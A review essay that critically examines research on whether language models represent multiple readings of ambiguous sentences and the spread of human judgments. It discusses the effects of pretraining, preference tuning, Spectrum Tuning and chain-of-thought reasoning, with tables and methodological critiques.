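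The results were mixed when two objects were joined. If an engineer attaches an engine to a boxcar and sends "it" somewhere, "it" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train they form. People use "it" more after "attached" than after "detached", and tend to understand it as the whole train. The models instead gave "it" a higher probability after "detached". Qwen's probabilities were 0.507 after "detached" and 0.363 after "attached". The paper prints the same figures for the other two models as it does for a different experiment, so one set may be a copying error, but this doesn't affect Qwen's figures.

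When the researchers added "the" to the end of the sentence, so that the next word had to name an object, Qwen assigned the whole, such as "train", a probability of 0.191 after "attached" and only 0.045 after "detached". The other models showed smaller differences in the same direction. This suggests that the models keep track of the new object, even though their use of "it" doesn't reflect this. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the researchers had kept only sentences in which the whole was among the 15 most likely next words after "attached … the".

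The answer format also affected whether two of these models, Qwen and Aya-Expanse-8B, appeared to detect ambiguity. Asked to choose whether "it" referred to the first object, the second, the whole or "any of the above objects", they almost never chose the last option. Yet when asked directly, they called "it" ambiguous every time. This fits the second explanation, that the models hold several readings and the format shows only one. But the direct question may itself have prompted a second reading. People might also prefer a specific object to "any of the above", and Dang and colleagues did not give them the prompts.

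### Requests with several valid answers

Choosing the wrong reading has more obvious consequences when a model carries out a request. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, give the example "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. In a simplified database query, the two readings differ only by a pair of brackets, so someone who doesn't read queries could not tell which one the model had chosen.

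Researchers tested Qwen3-4B, a small instruction-tuned model, on 131 ambiguous database requests and 123 ambiguous questions about a passage and an earlier conversation. With an ordinary prompt, the model never mentioned the ambiguity or asked what the user meant. The researchers also drew five and ten answers per item to see whether other readings would appear, and tried a prompt with instructions to look for different interpretations and give up to five answers.

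| Prompt | Questions with all valid answers | Database requests with all valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one answer | 10.6% | 0% |
| Ordinary, five samples | 17.9% | 0% |
| Ordinary, ten samples | 18.7% | 0% |
| Told to look for interpretations | 35.8% | 2.3% |

Taking ten samples instead of five added almost nothing. Saparina and Lapata conclude, in line with the first explanation, that the model keeps producing the same interpretation and that its output distribution doesn't inherently capture ambiguity.

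The sampling settings make this conclusion less certain. The researchers used the developers' recommended temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the distribution, and a top-p of 0.8, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach 80% of the total probability. If a single token, such as an opening bracket, decides between two readings, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, the temperature raises the first to just over 0.8. Top-p then removes the second, which would never appear however many samples were drawn. The experiment can therefore rule out an even split between readings, but not a minority reading with about a quarter of the probability. Repeating it at a temperature of 1 without top-p would settle whether there is such a reading.

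The model's trouble writing queries also lowers its scores on the database requests. It answered only 56.3% of the clear requests correctly, so it would have missed some valid answers even if it had considered every reading. But this can't explain all of the failures, because if the model had tried both readings of every request with two answers, and succeeded at the same rate on each, it would have got both right nearly a third of the time.

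Larger models did better when told to list the interpretations, but GPT-5.4 still gave all the valid answers to at most 16.0% of the database requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 14.5%. After Saparina and Lapata trained the 4-billion-parameter model with a reward for covering the valid answers, it gave all of them for 74.1% of the requests. The original training data had more than twice as many clear requests as ambiguous ones, and the rate fell to 9.2% when they didn't correct for this imbalance. A model trained mostly on clear requests gets most of its reward from giving one answer, so it learns to do that.

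These tests measure the share of requests for which the model gave every valid answer, which is a higher standard than people meet. No single person answering normally would give every valid answer, and a group might not either if most of them took the budget to apply to both genres. The results show that a user is unlikely to learn about the other readings, but they don't show that the model's answers vary less than people's would.

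### Ambiguous social situations

Some questions have no correct answer that a model could look up or work out. For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 prompts about puzzling behaviour by dates, teachers, supervisors and friends. In one, a woman laughed at everything the user said all evening but left without mentioning another meeting, and the user asks what that means. In March 2025, they sent each prompt once to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash, collecting 72 responses.

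Only 9 of the 72 responses (12.5%) left open what had happened, while 29 settled on a single account. Of those 29, 20 developed the user's own interpretation and 9 replaced it with a different one. The model developed the user's interpretation in 13 of the 36 responses where users described their own situation, compared with 7 of the 36 where the prompt described somebody else's.

That leaves 34 responses that neither kept the uncertainty open nor settled on one account. Yuan and colleagues count these as closing the question because they either gave advice that assumed one reading or used cautious words while favouring one conclusion. The rule about advice is strict. Yuan and colleagues criticise a response in which Gemini recommended a direct but gentle conversation with a friend who hadn't repaid a debt, but that advice is also sensible if you don't know whether the friend forgot or is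 avoiding you. The 40% of responses that settled on a single account are therefore better evidence than the headline figure of 87.5%.

The study is small, and one author coded all the responses, with no second coder to check agreement. Some responses settled on one account even though the models had been told they were helping to interpret an ambiguous situation. But friends who hear such stories often settle on one account too, and the study had no human group for comparison. It also collected only one response per model and prompt, so it can't separate the two explanations. GPT-4o might have given several different accounts if it had answered the same question 50 times.

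### Readings that models know but rarely use

Models can also leave out a reading because they haven't learned the answer to it. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned about only one of the films can give only one answer, even if it represents the question as ambiguous.

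To find out which valid answers a model could reliably give, the researchers rewrote each reading in AmbigQA as a clear question and sampled ten answers. They counted a valid answer as available to the model if at least nine of the ten matched it. Larger and more capable models had more of the valid answers available, but even the strongest fell well short of having them all. This is evidence against the idea that models are generally limited to one reading. But because the researchers had already spelled out the readings, the test doesn't show which ones models consider when they see the ambiguous question.

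In a second comparison, Tang and colleagues did use the ambiguous question. They asked for a single answer 50 times and, separately, for one list of all the answers that could be correct. They also adapted ICE, an existing method in which the model writes more specific versions of the question and then answers each one. The table shows how many of the answers available to GPT-5.5 each method recovered, averaged over the items. The first row covers 100 questions, mostly from AmbigQA, that the researchers had checked and corrected by hand.

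| Items | 50 single answers | One list | Specific questions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected questions | 58.0% | 68.6% | 84.8% |
| AmbigQA | 52.8% | 61.1% | 83.1% |
| Database requests | 49.0% | 55.7% | 62.2% |

One list contained more of the available answers than 50 single answers did. The prompt for single answers did not allow alternatives or requests for clarification, so part of the difference is due to the format. This partly supports the second explanation. But at a temperature of 1, a reading with a probability of 0.05 would appear at least once in 92% of sets of 50 answers. If GPT-5.5 never gave an answer in 50 attempts, it probably assigned that answer very little probability when it had to choose one. For those answers, the first explanation correctly describes the model's distribution, but it would be wrong to infer that the model can't find the reading, because it could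 produce the answer after writing the reading out.

The scores in the last column are slightly too high because the researchers tuned a cutoff for ICE on the same items. AmbigQA also has errors that affect every method. For example, it lists several answers to "Who has the highest number of likes on Instagram?" by adding different years, although the question has only one answer at any given time. The advantage of one list over 50 single answers is still about as large on the corrected questions.

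The studies that measured the probabilities of readings or drew many samples provide the best evidence about the two explanations. The logic test supports the first explanation most clearly, but only for models from 2022 and 2023. The results for GPT-5.5 are more recent, but Tang and colleagues compared its answers with a list of valid ones and ignored how likely each reading was. If 50 people were asked about the snake, most might also name the actor from the same film.

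## How pretraining and instruction tuning change the spread

A base model learns by predicting each next token of its training text, and its loss, cross-entropy, measures how bad each prediction is. As with human label distributions, the average loss is lowest when the model's prediction equals the true distribution of next tokens. Suppose "John and Anna are married" occurs 100 times in the training text, followed by "to" 60 times and by "but" 40 times. A model that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67, while one that predicts 0.98 and 0.02 has an average loss of 1.58. Pretraining therefore penalises a model for putting nearly all its probability on one continuation when writers use several.

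But p describes what writers wrote next, not how readers understood the sentence. A writer usually has one reading in mind, so the proportions partly reflect how often writers mean each reading. Annotators see the sentence without its context and may favour a different one. A base model that predicted text perfectly could therefore still fail to closely match the human label distribution.

### Why wide distributions are hard to learn

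*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that matching p also gets harder as p spreads over more tokens. By "ambiguity" they mean that many next tokens are plausible, which they note goes beyond the linguistic sense. "The cat sat on the" has a single meaning but is very ambiguous in their sense, because "mat", "floor" and "couch" could all follow. A sentence with two readings would hardly be ambiguous in their sense if a full stop nearly always came next.

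Their theory is about a model's last layer. The rest of the model turns the text so far into a vector of h numbers, and the last layer turns that vector into a score for each of the d tokens in the vocabulary. In the theory, every context has exactly k possible next tokens, all equally likely, and four difficulties grow with k.

The last layer can store fewer contexts when each has more likely tokens, because storing a context with k likely tokens is like storing k separate associations. The vectors for different contexts overlap slightly, so each stored context interferes with the scores of the others, and it interferes with more of them if it has more likely tokens. For n contexts, the variance of this interference is about nk/(hd). Once n exceeds roughly hd/k, the interference is large enough to hide the correct scores, so doubling k halves the number of contexts the layer can store.

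The vectors also need more dimensions, because a vector with few dimensions can't point towards many tokens at once. If the rest of the model produced ideal vectors, 2k dimensions would be enough to represent any set of k equally likely tokens exactly. Realistic vectors need more, by a factor that grows with log(d/k).

Learning starts more slowly because each likely token appears only once in every k occurrences of the context. Early in training, the KL divergence after time t is about log(d/k) − t/k, so it falls at a rate of 1/k.

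Finally, training text shows one next token at a time, not the whole distribution. Each occurrence raises the score of whichever token followed, so the scores keep fluctuating around the right values. In the theory, this leaves an error of (k − 1)/4k for k tokens, which is 0 for one token, 0.125 for two, 0.17 for three and close to 0.25 for many. Smaller training steps average over more occurrences, so a model whose step size shrinks during training should end up with a smaller error.

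Zucchet and colleagues tested these predictions on a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) with 4 million parameters. They trained it on artificial text in which each word depended only on the previous two, so they knew the true distribution of next words. Among contexts that occurred equally often, the model's error was larger where more next words were plausible. Using longer vectors, or training on the full distribution instead of sampled words, reduced the error mainly in these contexts. A larger model or longer training reduced it about equally in all contexts. They did not observe the predicted slower start, presumably because even the shortest training run had passed that stage.

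Nobody knows the true distribution for natural text, so they used the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model as a stand-in and measured how far the 1-billion-parameter version diverged from it. Again, the divergence was larger for contexts with more plausible next tokens, even among contexts that were about equally familiar. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from artificial text, because the larger model's own errors may account for some of the divergence.

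These limits probably matter little for a choice between two or three readings. Three equally likely labels would need only six numbers under the theory's ideal conditions, and language models often use thousands. The error also doesn't explain why models commit to one reading, because the small transformer's distributions were too wide: it put some probability on words that never followed.

### What preference training rewards

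Preference training has a different target. In a common form, the model gets a reward r(y) for a response y and a penalty for moving away from the base model's distribution. The distribution that best balances the two is

σ(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model gives two readings probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. If responses based on either reading earn the same reward, the split doesn't change. If the first earns 3β more, its odds are multiplied by about 20, and its probability rises to 0.96. When β is small, even a slight preference among raters can nearly eliminate a reading that the base model gave almost half of its probability.

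*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann et al., 2025) attributes the narrowing to the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining minimises KL(p‖q), which is large if the model misses anything that occurs in the text. Preference training minimises KL(q‖σ), which lets the model concentrate its probability on one part of its target. This can't be the whole explanation, because both divergences are zero when a model matches its target exactly, and in the example the target itself gives the second reading a probability of only 0.04. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025) suggests that the narrowing also arises because most instruction tuning uses tasks with a single correct answer. It doesn't compare models at different stages of tuning, which would help to separate the two causes.

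### CHA-Gen and its detection tests

The most detailed comparison of base and tuned models on ambiguous sentences uses CHA-Gen, Mo and colleagues' dataset of 5,712 short Chinese sentences and phrases. The dataset has 2,414 ambiguous examples and 3,298 unambiguous ones, covering 18 grammatical patterns that can produce two readings. Language models generated most of the examples, a parser and DeepSeek-R1 filtered them, and two annotators reviewed those DeepSeek-R1 had labeled ambiguous.

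Mo and colleagues asked 12 tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, whether each sentence was ambiguous. Always answering "no" would have been right 57.7% of the time, and only two models did better, at 58.3% and 62.7%. When the models had to pick the more ambiguous of two similar sentences, they were right 50.6 to 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many models gave the same answer to almost every sentence, so the researchers caution that one-word answers may underestimate how much information models have about ambiguity.

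They also read the explanations that Qwen3-32B wrote when asked to reason step by step, and found three kinds of failure:

- It missed the second reading. One phrase can mean "the gardener who tends the garden" or "take care of the garden's gardener", and the model found only the first.
- It blamed something that isn't an ambiguity in the relevant sense. For example, it called a sentence ambiguous because it didn't say who liked Xiaoming, when the real question was whether Xiaoming was the one who liked or the one whom somebody liked. Its answer was correct, but its reason wasn't.
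- It found both readings and then dismissed one. It noted that a phrase could mean "all the damaged machinery" or "completely damaged machinery", decided that the first was more natural, and answered that the phrase was clear.

The last failure suggests that the model treated "ambiguous" as "having no clearly preferred reading." Under that definition, ambiguity depends more on whether readers would disagree than on whether a second reading exists.

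### Fifty translations of each sentence

Translating an ambiguous sentence into English often forces a choice between readings without any mention of ambiguity. Mo and colleagues had base and tuned models translate 2,414 ambiguous sentences and 856 similar clear ones 50 times each. A classifier trained on GPT-4.1's judgments grouped the translations by meaning. The semantic entropy of these groups, averaged over all the sentences, was 1.17 for the Qwen2.5-32B base model and 0.30 for the tuned version.

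The table lists the entropies by sentence type for the five models tested in both versions. The ratios are calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Base, ambiguous and clear | Tuned, ambiguous and clear | Difference, base and tuned | Ratio, base and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.61, 1.31 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.30, 0.06 | 1.23, 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.55, 1.30 | 0.36, 0.29 | 0.25, 0.07 | 1.19, 1.23 |
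| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.23, 0.99 | 0.31, 0.25 | 0.24, 0.07 | 1.24, 1.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.32, 1.07 | 0.41, 0.31 | 0.25, 0.10 | 1.23, 1.33 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.20, 0.98 | 0.31, 0.24 | 0.21, 0.07 | 1.22, 1.28 |

Mo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models overconfident and that base models better capture the different meanings. The differences in entropy support this. If ambiguity adds entropy on top of unrelated variation, tuning removed 72% of the added entropy in Qwen2.5-32B.

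But tuning also removed 75% of the entropy on clear sentences. The ratio of entropy on ambiguous sentences to entropy on clear ones therefore barely changed, and it rose slightly in four of the five models. On CHAmbi, an older Chinese dataset that the study also used, it rose in all five. So part of the drop in entropy may reflect a general loss of variation rather than a loss of sensitivity to ambiguity.

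Much of the base models' variation was unrelated to ambiguity. Their entropy on clear sentences was 0.99, equivalent to about 2.7 equally common meanings, although each sentence has only one. Mistranslations and grouping errors could both contribute. The base models' translations had lower estimated quality on average than the tuned models', though their best translation out of each 50 was better.

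Mo and colleagues also counted how often the ambiguous sentence in a pair had the higher entropy, which doesn't depend on how large the entropies are, and base models did better on this measure too. Ties may account for some of their advantage, because a tuned model that gives one meaning 50 times for each sentence has zero entropy on both. The base models also received plain-text prompts while the tuned ones received a chat format, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of training.

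### When tuning changes the preferred reading

Tuning also affects which reading a model prefers. One phrase in CHA-Gen can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The table shows the share of the 50 translations with each meaning. Some shares don't add up to 100% because the researchers left out poor translations and those with other meanings.

| Model | Base: cat protects owner | Base: protect owner's cat | Tuned: cat protects owner | Tuned: protect owner's cat |
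|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 46% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 42% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4% | 86% | 0% | 100% |

In the two larger models, tuning strengthened a preference that the base model already had. In the two smaller ones, it turned a fairly even split into a single reading. On another phrase, tuning reversed Qwen3-14B's preference. The base model gave the meaning "all the sealed packages" in 70% of its translations and "completely sealed packages" in 24%, while the tuned version gave the second meaning in 96%. A lower sampling temperature is unlikely to cause such a reversal. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common reversals are.

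The study didn't measure how often people choose each reading. Its two annotators decided whether sentences were ambiguous, but nobody asked a group of Chinese speakers how they understood them. If 95% of readers thought of a cat that protects its owner, the tuned Qwen3-8B would be closer to people than its base model is. Another sentence can mean "it protects the weak" or "it's the weak who protect". Even the base models never gave the second meaning, but readers might rarely think of it either. The entropies therefore show that tuning narrows the spread, but they don't show that it makes the match to people worse.

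The tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B each always chose the same reading of the cat phrase, but not the same one as each other. If a share s of people take one of the two readings and the rest take the other, the models' total variation distances from people are 1 − s and s. These distances add up to 1 for any s, so at least one of them must be 0.5 or more.

### Base and tuned models compared with people

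Studies that compare models with human distributions conflict on whether tuning helps, largely because they obtain the models' distributions in different ways. For both base and tuned models, Sorensen and colleagues computed the probability of each valid answer and compared the result with seven target distributions, mostly of human opinions, ratings and judgments. Across three model families, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the targets was 0.083 for base models and 0.228 for tuned ones. The tuned model was further from the target in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on random draws from an urn, which is not a test of human answers.

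The base models assigned only about half of their probability to valid answers. The comparison left out the rest and rescaled what remained. The effect of tuning varied between model families. It raised the average divergence from 0.083 to 0.263 for Gemma 3 12B, but only from 0.090 to 0.150 for Llama 3.1 8B.

SimBench's results are more favourable to tuning. The benchmark contains 20 datasets of human answers, including 500 items from ChaosNLI, and measures how closely a model matches them, with a uniform guess scoring 0 and a perfect match scoring 100. The tuned Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.6, compared with 13.3 for its base model. Tuned models generally did better than base models above about 10 billion parameters, but often did worse below that size.

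The benefit of tuning depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models and grouped the questions by the entropy of people's answers, rescaled so that 1 means an even split over all the options. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed, made no difference at an entropy of about 0.8, and lowered scores above that. The correlation between entropy and the benefit of tuning was −0.94.

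If people split 50, 40 and 10 percent across the three labels of an NLI item, the rescaled entropy is 0.86, in the range where tuning hurt. For the five-to-four split on "John and Anna are married", it is 0.63, because nobody chose the third label. Going by the average trend, tuning would help on that item even though people are almost evenly divided. But the trend comes from all the datasets pooled together, so it may not hold for NLI. Part of the trend may also be automatic, since hedging scores well on questions that divide people.

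Hu and colleagues used first-token probabilities for base models but stated proportions for tuned ones, because they had found that stated proportions gave much better results after tuning. The tuned models' scores therefore reflect their estimates of the spread, so the scores don't contradict the results of Sorensen and colleagues. Tuning can make a model better at estimating how people will answer while making its own answers less varied.

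A statistical analysis in SimBench estimates that tuning lowered models' scores by 1.74 points by reducing entropy and raised them by 6.46 points through its other effects. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to better instruction following, but part of it could come from the change from first-token probabilities to stated proportions.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that tuned models did at least as well as their base models in every family it tested. However, its benchmark tests knowledge of real-world distributions, not of how readers answer a question, and all the models did poorly on it.

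Predictions of people's choices in games show a pattern similar to SimBench's. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on more than 10,000 human decisions. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, base models beat tuned models at predicting people's choices by nearly 10 to 1. Tuned models were better on one-shot games and lotteries, and in the first round of the longer games. The researchers suggest that tuned models predict well when people follow the textbook solution, and badly when choices depend on factors such as retaliation for an earlier move. Tuned models might similarly do best on sentences where most people take the standard reading, but neither this study nor SimBench tested ambiguous sentences separately.

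### Training that preserves the spread

Cross-entropy training on majority labels makes a model overconfident on disputed items, because the loss is lowest when the majority label has a probability of 1. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) therefore argues for using the human label distribution as the target, and Kohli's results for a small classifier support this.

Adjusting a model's confidence after training doesn't predict the spread of human ratings as well as training on that spread. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 online comments that five people had rated for severity as cyberbullying. A model trained on the distributions of ratings predicted them better than models trained without them, even after all of them had received the same calibration. It did better on total variation, the Brier score and a logarithmic score. On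 comments that divided people, a baseline with an adjusted temperature still put most of its probability on one rating.

This kind of training needs several labels per item, which are expensive to collect. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* tests whether the labels are worth the expense by comparing small classifiers trained on human labels with the best results from prompted language models. The classifiers predicted disagreement better on all the emotion data, on randomly chosen hate speech posts and on the most disputed chatbot answers. The language models did better on randomly chosen chatbot answers and the most disputed hate speech posts.

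Other methods start from a base model and replace ordinary instruction tuning. Centaur is a group of Llama models fine-tuned on human choices in psychology experiments. In SimBench, the 70-billion-parameter Centaur scored higher than its base model and kept the base model's strength on questions that divide people. But it scored only 8.5, well below the 16.6 of the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

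Sorensen and colleagues propose Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, such as survey questions, annotators' labels and draws from random distributions. Each training example contains a task description followed by several answers in random order. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it, with cross-entropy computed only on the answers. It has only the description when it predicts the first answer, so the loss is lowest if the probability it gives each answer matches how often that answer occurs. For later answers, it has to adjust to the particular person or distribution that produced the earlier ones.

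On the seven target distributions, which came from sources not used in training, Spectrum Tuning lowered the average divergence from the base models' 0.083 to 0.069. It was significantly better than the base model in 10 of the 21 comparisons, worse in one and about equal in the rest. The models also gave over 90% of their probability to valid answers.

When the researchers started from instruction-tuned models instead of base models, the average divergence after Spectrum Tuning was again 0.069. Instruction tuning had therefore not permanently removed the models' ability to produce a realistic spread, since about 38,800 training sequences were enough to restore or reteach it.

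The method produces a weaker chat model than ordinary instruction tuning does. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, the Spectrum-Tuned Gemma model scored 5.9, close to the base model's 6.9 and far below the ordinary tuned version's 53.8. Sorensen and colleagues leave open whether one model can do well at both chat and the tasks the method improves, and they tested only models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

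They also didn't test the method on unseen ambiguity data. AmbiEnt and VariErr NLI were among the training tasks, and none of the test tasks involved ambiguous sentences. In the 2025 shared task, Sorensen and Choi used similar training on more than 40 datasets, but it made no difference to the results on VariErr NLI. So the gains on opinions and ratings may not extend to sentences with several readings.

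## How reasoning before the answer changes the spread

A reasoning model writes out a chain of reasoning, r, before it answers. Its overall probability for a label y therefore depends on all the chains it might write about the text x:

P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(y | x, r), summed over all chains r

Suppose a model labels the "John and Anna are married" pair 100 times. Its reasoning reaches "neutral" in 60 runs and "contradiction" in 40, and each time the model then gives that label a probability of 0.99. The sampled answers split about 60 to 40, close to the crowdworkers' five to four, but the first-token probabilities after any single chain of reasoning show almost no spread. So reasoning may seem to narrow a model's distribution when researchers look at the probabilities after one chain, but not when they look at answers sampled across many.

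Two studies seem to have opposite findings on whether reasoning helps. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (first released in June 2025) reports that reasoning models did worse than instruction-tuned ones on the items that divided people most. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning brought models closer to the human distributions in ChaosNLI.

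### Reasoning models against instruction-tuned models

Ni and colleagues paired five reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series with instruction-tuned models built on the same bases. The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned models answered both directly and after reasoning step by step. The five pairs were tested on five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers, with and without worked examples in the prompt, which made 50 settings. The main analysis used stated proportions, which had matched people's answers better than sampled answers had.

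The researchers used 1,000 random items per dataset and 200 disputed ones, where a third to a half of the annotators chose the minority label. The table shows how often one method beat another.

| Comparison | Distance, disputed items | Distance, random items | Variance correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model beats instruction-tuned model | 18% | 62% | 40% |
| Step-by-step beats direct answer | 70% | 72% | 64% |
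| Reasoning extended once beats normal length | 60% | 65% | 62.5% |
| Reasoning extended twice beats normal length | 57.5% | 72.5% | 60% |

For the last two rows, which cover 40 settings, the researchers made the model keep reasoning by replacing the marker that ends the reasoning with the word "Wait". Only the 65% was statistically significant, so longer reasoning brought no reliable gain and no clear harm.

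According to the paper's full results, the 18% is the share of settings (9 of 50) in which the reasoning model beat the better of the instruction-tuned model's two runs, one with direct answers and one with step-by-step answers. The reasoning models won in 11 settings against the step-by-step answers and in 25 against the direct answers. So they did about as well as instruction-tuned models that didn't reason, and worse than those that did.

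Most of the losses came from the four smaller reasoning models, which won only 4 of their 40 settings. These models are "distilled", meaning they learned to reason by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 itself learned through reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and it won 5 of 10 settings against DeepSeek-V3, two of them by only 0.001. Ni and colleagues suggest that this kind of reinforcement learning harms a model's ability to represent several debatable answers. The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 tests this most directly, and it split evenly, although ten settings are too few to rule out a difference.

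Step-by-step prompting helped mainly when the prompt contained no worked examples. It beat direct answers on disputed items in 24 of 25 settings without examples, but in only 11 of 25 with them. Part of the gain may come from the wording of the step-by-step prompt, which in the hate speech version asked for reasoning about "the clarity or ambiguity of the post's content". The reasoning models got the direct-answer prompt, which told them to consider possible disagreement but not to focus their reasoning on ambiguity.

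A method can also do better on the disputed items by moving all its estimates towards 50%, without getting better at telling which items divide people. The minority share on these items is always between a third and a half, so a model that answered "50%" every time would be off by at most 17 percentage points. Averaged over models and datasets, every method was off by 21 to 26 points.

There is some evidence that the non-reasoning models predicted more disagreement overall. Among 40 posts from the hate speech data on which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 gave very different estimates, V3 predicted more disagreement in 87.5%. That would make V3 more accurate on disputed items and less accurate where people agree, which fits the reasoning models' 62% win rate on random items. The variance correlation, which doesn't improve when a model simply predicts more disagreement on every item, did not differ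 significantly between the two kinds of model.

In 85% of the cases the researchers examined, the reasoning model relied on the annotation guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way. For example, R1 did not count "the left" as a protected group, while V3's answer took into account that people on the left might find a post offensive. The researchers chose these cases because the models disagreed, so the 85% figure doesn't describe the datasets as a whole.

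The result reversed when Ni and colleagues sampled ten answers instead of asking for a proportion. On disputed items, the reasoning models beat the better instruction-tuned run in 26 of 40 settings. This is not good evidence that they represented disagreement better, because the prompt asked which label most people would choose. A model unsure of the majority would give mixed answers and come closer to an even split. But the reversal does show that the 18% depends on how the researchers asked the question.

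### The same models before and after reasoning

Chen and colleagues tested seven open reasoning models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model to choose one label for every ChaosNLI item. They then compared the model's scores for the answer letters before any reasoning with its scores after it finished reasoning. The table shows the results on the MNLI items.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | JSD before | JSD after |
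|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.688 | 0.644 | 0.093 | 0.080 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.666 | 0.689 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.734 | 0.672 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.088 | 0.082 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 0.670 | 0.640 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.705 | 0.614 | 0.077 | 0.083 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.437 | 0.672 | 0.095 | 0.077 |

Across MNLI, SNLI and αNLI, JSD fell in 19 of 21 cases. The exceptions were Seed on MNLI and SNLI. Accuracy rose for all seven models on SNLI and αNLI but fell for five of them on MNLI, so a lower JSD did not always come with higher accuracy.

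The scores before reasoning are an artificial baseline, because developers train these models to reason first. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b was less accurate on MNLI than always picking the most common label, which would be right 46% of the time. Some of the improvement may come from letting the models work as they were trained to.

To find out whether the reasoning text or the model was responsible, the researchers exchanged the texts. Each of the seven models read the reasoning of all seven and then answered, which gave 49 combinations per dataset. They described the score of model i with text j as

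y(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + e(i, j)

where μ is the overall average, a(i) the effect of the model, b(j) the effect of the text, and e(i, j) whatever remains. They then calculated how much of the variance in the scores each part explained. If all seven models reached the same accuracy with Qwen's reasoning, and all reached another accuracy with Olmo's, the text would explain 100%.

| Items | Accuracy: text, model | JSD: text, model | Ranking of labels: text, model |
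|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 99.5%, 0.1% | 8.7%, 83.3% | 13.1%, 71.1% |
| SNLI | 98.6%, 0.2% | 22.2%, 67.7% | 3.3%, 81.7% |
| αNLI | 99.4%, 0.1% | 15.2%, 76.9% | 99.4%, 0.1% |

The last column gives Spearman's correlation between people's ranking of the labels and the model's. αNLI has only two labels, so there the correlation measures the same thing as accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning determines the top answer, while the model's own tendencies determine how it divides the remaining probability.

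The reasoning usually ends by naming an answer, which makes the 99% figure for accuracy less surprising. In one example, gpt-oss wrote "Thus choose A". The researchers also cut each chain into ten parts and had the models answer after each one. On MNLI, the text explained 4.3% of the variance in accuracy halfway through, 65.2% after nine parts and 99.5% at the end. Much of the final effect may therefore come from models copying a stated conclusion, but the study did not test chains with the conclusion removed.

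The percentages also don't show how large the differences were. After reasoning, the seven models' JSDs on MNLI ranged only from 0.072 to 0.083 when each used its own chain.

### How the scores became probabilities

The JSD results have a more serious problem. Instead of applying softmax, which gives the probabilities a model actually answers from, Chen and colleagues divided each answer letter's score by the sum of the scores:

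p(k) = z(k) / Σ z(j)

They report that the scores were usually above 10, and dividing such scores by their sum makes the labels look almost equally likely. The invented example below shows this effect for an item where people's shares are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The scores are 20, 19 and 18 before reasoning, and 24, 18 and 15 afterwards.

| Conversion | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Total variation from people, before and after |
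|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 | 0.35, 0.28 |
| Softmax | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.997, 0.002, <0.001 | 0.04, 0.30 |

Reasoning appears to bring the model closer to people when its scores are normalized by division. With softmax, the same scores show the model matching people well before reasoning and becoming almost certain afterward.

The published JSDs suggest that the distributions really were this flat. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* reports that a model assigning every label the same probability has an average Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.302 on MNLI, 0.383 on SNLI and 0.321 on αNLI. Squaring these numbers gives divergences of about 0.091, 0.147 and 0.103, and the true average divergences can't be lower if both papers used the same logarithm. Before reasoning, Qwen scored 0.093, 0.144 and 0.108,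 about the same as a uniform guess.

This comparison treats the newer paper's scores as divergences, although the paper's formula includes a square root that would make them distances. If they were distances, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score of 0.072 on MNLI would almost equal the 0.070 measured between two groups of 100 people. That is hard to believe, because the model missed the majority label on a third of the items.

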